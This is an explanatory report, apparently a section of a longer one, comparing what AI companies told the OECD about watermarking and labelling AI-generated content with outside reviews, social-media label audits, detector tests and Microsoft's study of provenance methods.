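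Question 5b has no such limit. It asks whether an organisation uses marks that identify content from advanced AI systems, whoever built them. For example, a company might offer a tool for making advertisements that gets its pictures from DALL·E through Microsoft's Azure. Microsoft supplies each picture with Content Credentials and a hidden watermark. The company didn't build the model, but if its software compresses the pictures and discards the metadata to save space, the credentials never reach the public. Salesforce lets customers use outside models and NTT builds on existing ones, so both could have reported whether they preserve a supplier's marks, but neither did.

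## Outside reviews of the reports and checks on the products

Researchers and journalists have examined the companies' claims about content marking. Some read the 2025 reports and judged how informative the answers were. Others tested products, for example by generating images and posting them online. None of the testers set out to verify the reports, but some of their results are relevant to particular answers.

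### Reviews of the 2025 reports

*How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025), the OECD's own study of the first 20 reports, covers marking most extensively. According to the OECD's summary, most organisations disclose AI use through user policies and interface design, while larger firms are piloting watermarks and signed metadata. In its press release, the OECD (2025) wrote that such tools "remain limited beyond some large firms".

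The companies' answers mostly support this, but "piloting" is too weak a word for what some of them reported. Microsoft reported credentials on every DALL·E image from five of its services, which is a normal product feature. The study does not include Amazon, which reported the most consistent marking, because Amazon submitted its report about five weeks after the study came out.

The OECD also runs the framework, so it has an interest in the exercise looking worthwhile. Its summary calls the framework a "quiet but significant revolution". The finding on marking is easier to believe because it is less flattering.

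University of Tokyo researchers interviewed 11 of the first 19 participants, mainly Japanese companies but also four US firms, and held a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025. *Feedback on a quiet revolution in AI transparency* presents their findings, which concern the reports in general and not content marking. Companies had written for five different audiences: international bodies, policymakers, business partners, the public and their own staff. Some were unsure whether to describe particular models or company-wide policy. This may explain why the answers on marking differ so much in kind, since a company writing for corporate clients would describe a licence agreement and one writing for the public would describe an on-screen notice.

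The broadest review is the Brookings report by Bogen and colleagues, several of whom work at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US nonprofit. They read all 24 reports, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed designers of the framework, civil society groups and companies. They recruited survey respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the survey can't show how widely known the framework is. Even in this group, about half knew of it only in outline.

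Their main criticisms also concern the reports as a whole:

- A third of the organisations relied heavily on links, and some used a link in place of an answer.
- Most did not clearly separate measures already in use from planned or piloted ones.
- Few gave numbers, such as error rates, that would show whether a measure works.
- Many of the OECD's questions took the form "Does your organization do X?" and did not draw out what the organisation actually does.

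Brookings discloses that Google, Microsoft and Amazon are donors and that one author, Joshua Meltzer, had moved to Amazon Web Services by the time the review came out. The review does not seem lenient toward large companies. It says that firms under heavy public scrutiny may give less detail even though they have the capacity to give more.

### The criticisms applied to Google's answer

The reviewers did not assess the answers on marking individually, but their criticisms can easily be tested on Google's answer to question 5b, one of the fullest.

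Google separated plans from practice fairly well, presenting SynthID as already in use and its C2PA work as unfinished. Only the "more services" to follow had no names or dates. Google also gave much more detail than a yes, listing the media it marks.

The main weakness is the lack of numbers, so readers can't tell whether the detector finds the watermark in 99% of cropped images or 60%. The criticism about links applies better to Anthropic, whose whole answer to 5b was a link.

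A better answer could be short. For example, a company could write that it watermarks all images from a named generator, that its detector finds the mark in a given percentage of those images after cropping, and that it wrongly flags a given percentage of ordinary photographs. Bogen and colleagues recommended that the OECD publish short examples of good reporting and that companies answer in the form itself, even if they paste in text from elsewhere.

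### Flexibility and ranking

Because the questions were open and there was no page limit, a very small consultancy and a maker of frontier models could both take part. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of specific models, and one wrote mainly about models. A stricter format would probably have suited some of them badly, but the loose one makes their answers hard to compare.

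Several participants strongly objected when the Tokyo researchers presented a draft scoring system at their June meeting. They feared that simple rankings would discourage companies from taking part and lead to reports written for show. The OECD also records the worry that ranking "could penalise honesty".

This worry is justified for content marking. Scoring 5b by counting answers that appear to be yes would rank SoftBank above NTT, even though SoftBank's marking was still at the research stage and NTT's explanation for not labelling its text is more useful.

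But that is an argument against crude scores, and a table of detection rates wouldn't need a score. Companies may also resist closer comparison because it could expose gaps in their practices, as Bogen and colleagues point out.

### What HAIP 2.0 changed

The OECD launched HAIP 2.0 on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. According to the OECD (2026), the new version distinguishes between model developers, application developers and deployers, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. This should help with content marking, because many of the 2025 answers on that topic came from companies that had little to mark.

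Content authentication and provenance is still the fifth of seven themes. The larger change is that several questions now combine tick-boxes with free text, as the OECD's *Inside AI risk management* explains. Readers can count how many organisations report a practice and read how each one carries it out.

This helps more with marking if detection, labelling and watermarking have separate boxes. A single box for all three would have the same flaw as the old question 5b. Even with separate boxes, a company could tick "watermarking" when only one of its five generators has a watermark. It would still have to explain in the free text which one, and how well the mark survives editing.

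The OECD received 31 reports between June and September 2026. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December, is an example of what the new format makes possible. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Twenty of these report specific practices for identifying agents' risks, and eight describe assessing the whole system, including the tools and data an agent can reach.

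These figures sensibly leave out organisations that have no agents. A similar figure for marking would be the percentage of organisations using a watermark among those that generate images, though it would still be based on what organisations say they do.

When HAIP 2.0 opened, more than 50 organisations had pledged to report, but at least two of them, Mistral AI and SoftBank, had not reported by 19 November. The OECD will use reports that arrive by 15 January 2027 in its next full analysis.

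Companies that operate in Europe have already done some of the work. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, compared HAIP 2.0 with the EU's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which is separate from the EU code on marking content. According to the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, 80% of the HAIP questions refer to requirements that the EU rules cover, and 58% of those, or a little under half of all the questions, show strong or partial alignment.

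*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes the Hiroshima framework as "voluntary, self-attested and unverified". The study is about AI risk in general and doesn't cover content marking. It searched public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies and found that 32 of the top 100 acknowledged no AI risks. The sample includes only listed companies, so several leading AI developers are missing.

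They still see a use for early, uneven reporting, and compare it with company reports on carbon emissions. Those reports were inconsistent at first, then followed a common framework, and later became compulsory in some places. After the United Kingdom required listed companies to report emissions, the companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers. By contrast, the EU made content marks compulsory before companies had a common way to report how well the marks work.

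### A comparison of public statements

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, compared watermarking at eight AI companies. It reviewed what the companies had published and did not test their products. Three of the eight (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) had submitted HAIP reports. The others were Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

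| Company | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None found | No image generator |
| OpenAI | No | Metadata, no watermark |
| Google | SynthID | SynthID |
| Meta | None found | Visible label, hidden watermark and metadata in Meta AI |
| xAI | None found | None found |

The entries for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agree with their HAIP reports. This is weak confirmation, because the institute relied on the companies' statements, as the OECD did. For text from the three Chinese developers, the institute entered "yes" because a Chinese national standard requires labels, but the companies may not comply with it.

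According to the comparison, OpenAI had developed a text watermark by 2024 but held it back because it was concerned about tampering and about stigma for people who write in English as a second language. OpenAI left this out of its HAIP report. Its answer to question 5b doesn't mention text, and readers could not have known that OpenAI had decided to withhold a text watermark.

Several entries are now out of date. OpenAI has added watermarks to images and some text. Anthropic has also announced a text watermark, according to *What A Claude Watermark Can & Can't Tell You About Authorship* (Southern, 2026). In November 2025, Google limited its SynthID detector to journalists, media professionals and researchers approved through a waiting list, but it has since opened the detector to the public.

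### Tests with real images and videos

*Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025) covers 50 widely used image generators. The researchers judged that 19 of them (38%) had adequate watermarking and four (8%) had adequate labelling of deepfakes. The sample represents the wider market, not the organisations that reported to the OECD, so it can't show whether any one report was accurate. But the results suggest that the large companies' answers on images describe better practice than most users of image generators would encounter.

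Other testers checked whether people see labels on AI content on social media. A label appears only if the generator marks the file, the mark survives the upload, and the platform reads it and tells the viewer. In 2025, Indicator, a publication about online deception, published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. In a smaller test for The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters uploaded one AI video to eight apps, and only one app told users that it wasn't real.

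Indicator published a second audit, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, in March 2026. The tester made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled the largest share, 67%. YouTube labelled roughly half, TikTok labelled about a third, and Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

LinkedIn and Pinterest scored the same but missed content from different companies. According to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, LinkedIn recognised everything from Google and OpenAI but nothing from Meta, while Pinterest recognised content from OpenAI and Meta but not from Google. Google and OpenAI both attached C2PA metadata but used different versions of the standard, and Pinterest could read only OpenAI's. LinkedIn would therefore label a picture from Gemini, while Pinterest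 would leave the same file unlabelled.

This audit comes closest to checking the companies' answers. LinkedIn's perfect record with OpenAI's content suggests that OpenAI was attaching credentials, as it had reported a year earlier. That record also fits Microsoft's report that LinkedIn automatically labels files with C2PA data. LinkedIn missed Meta's content, but this doesn't necessarily count against Microsoft, because Pinterest recognised that content by another kind of tag. YouTube's result reflects less well on Google, which had reported in April 2025 that it was building C2PA into the service.

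### Tests of the detectors

In August 2026 Indicator reported that it had looked for detectors from thirteen companies, found six, and fooled five of them.

OpenAI's detection tool does not support video, although the company reported marks on Sora videos in 2025. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that Google's detector covers content from four companies. Google deletes uploads after returning a result but keeps a "media signature" for 24 hours. It also bars bulk queries.

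A limit on queries also has a security purpose. An attacker with unlimited access to a detector can alter an image slightly, check it, and repeat until the detector no longer finds the mark. In their paper for Microsoft, Young and colleagues recommend that a company add safeguards, such as several watermarks or unique keys, before opening its detector to the public.

### Microsoft's study of the methods

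Young and colleagues worked out what a checking tool could conclude if a company used signed metadata, a hidden watermark and a fingerprint together, with databases linking the three. They did not test a product either. Signed metadata can give three results: the record matches the file, it doesn't match, or it is missing. The watermark and the fingerprint can each give five. That makes 75 combinations in theory, and the researchers identified 60 that could occur after errors and attacks.

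Only 20 of the 60 justify high confidence that the file is unchanged and that its history is as the signer stated. All 20 come down to two situations:

1. The file has a valid signed record, and the record matches the file.
2. The file has a watermark that leads to a stored copy of the record, and that copy matches the file.

The match depends on a hash, a short code that software computes from the file. The hash changes if anyone alters the file. Some combinations are much more common than others, so the 20 out of 60 is not a success rate. Young and colleagues expect most files to give no useful result until more companies adopt C2PA. They also assume the company creates and signs the content in a secure data centre. A camera or laptop that signs files offline is easier to tamper with.

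By this standard, a watermark that survives a screenshot is less valuable than the companies imply in their reports. If someone posts a screenshot of an AI-made picture, the watermark may still lead to the original record, but the screenshot's hash won't match. Young and colleagues would treat this as a low-confidence result. They suggest that public tools consider omitting such results, or at least clearly separate them from the rest, and that forensic investigators get access to them.

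They have good reason to be cautious. Suppose someone uses an AI tool to erase a speck from the sky in a genuine news photo. The tool correctly marks the photo as AI-edited. A detector that shows only "AI" then makes a real event look fake, even though every part of the system worked as intended. The authors propose showing the original picture and the area that changed, which requires the signed record.

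Still, people who find a suspicious picture online will often have only a screenshot, and a watermark that points to a generator is better than nothing if the tool explains its limits. Microsoft helped found C2PA, so it is also not a neutral judge of how much should depend on C2PA records. But its researchers say they expect advanced attackers, such as those working for governments, to defeat all three methods, and they note that some laws ask for marks more permanent than anyone can make.

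The study largely leaves out text. C2PA metadata works only in formats that can hold it, such as PDF and Office files, and OpenAI's own tests later showed weaknesses in text watermarks. Companies have begun to add text watermarks anyway under EU law. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) points out that Article 50 of the AI Act requires marks to be detectable but does not require companies to evaluate them under a shared protocol or allow independent audits. Companies may also control the only tools that can detect their marks. The researchers warn that without outside evaluation, watermarking could become a "compliance ritual".
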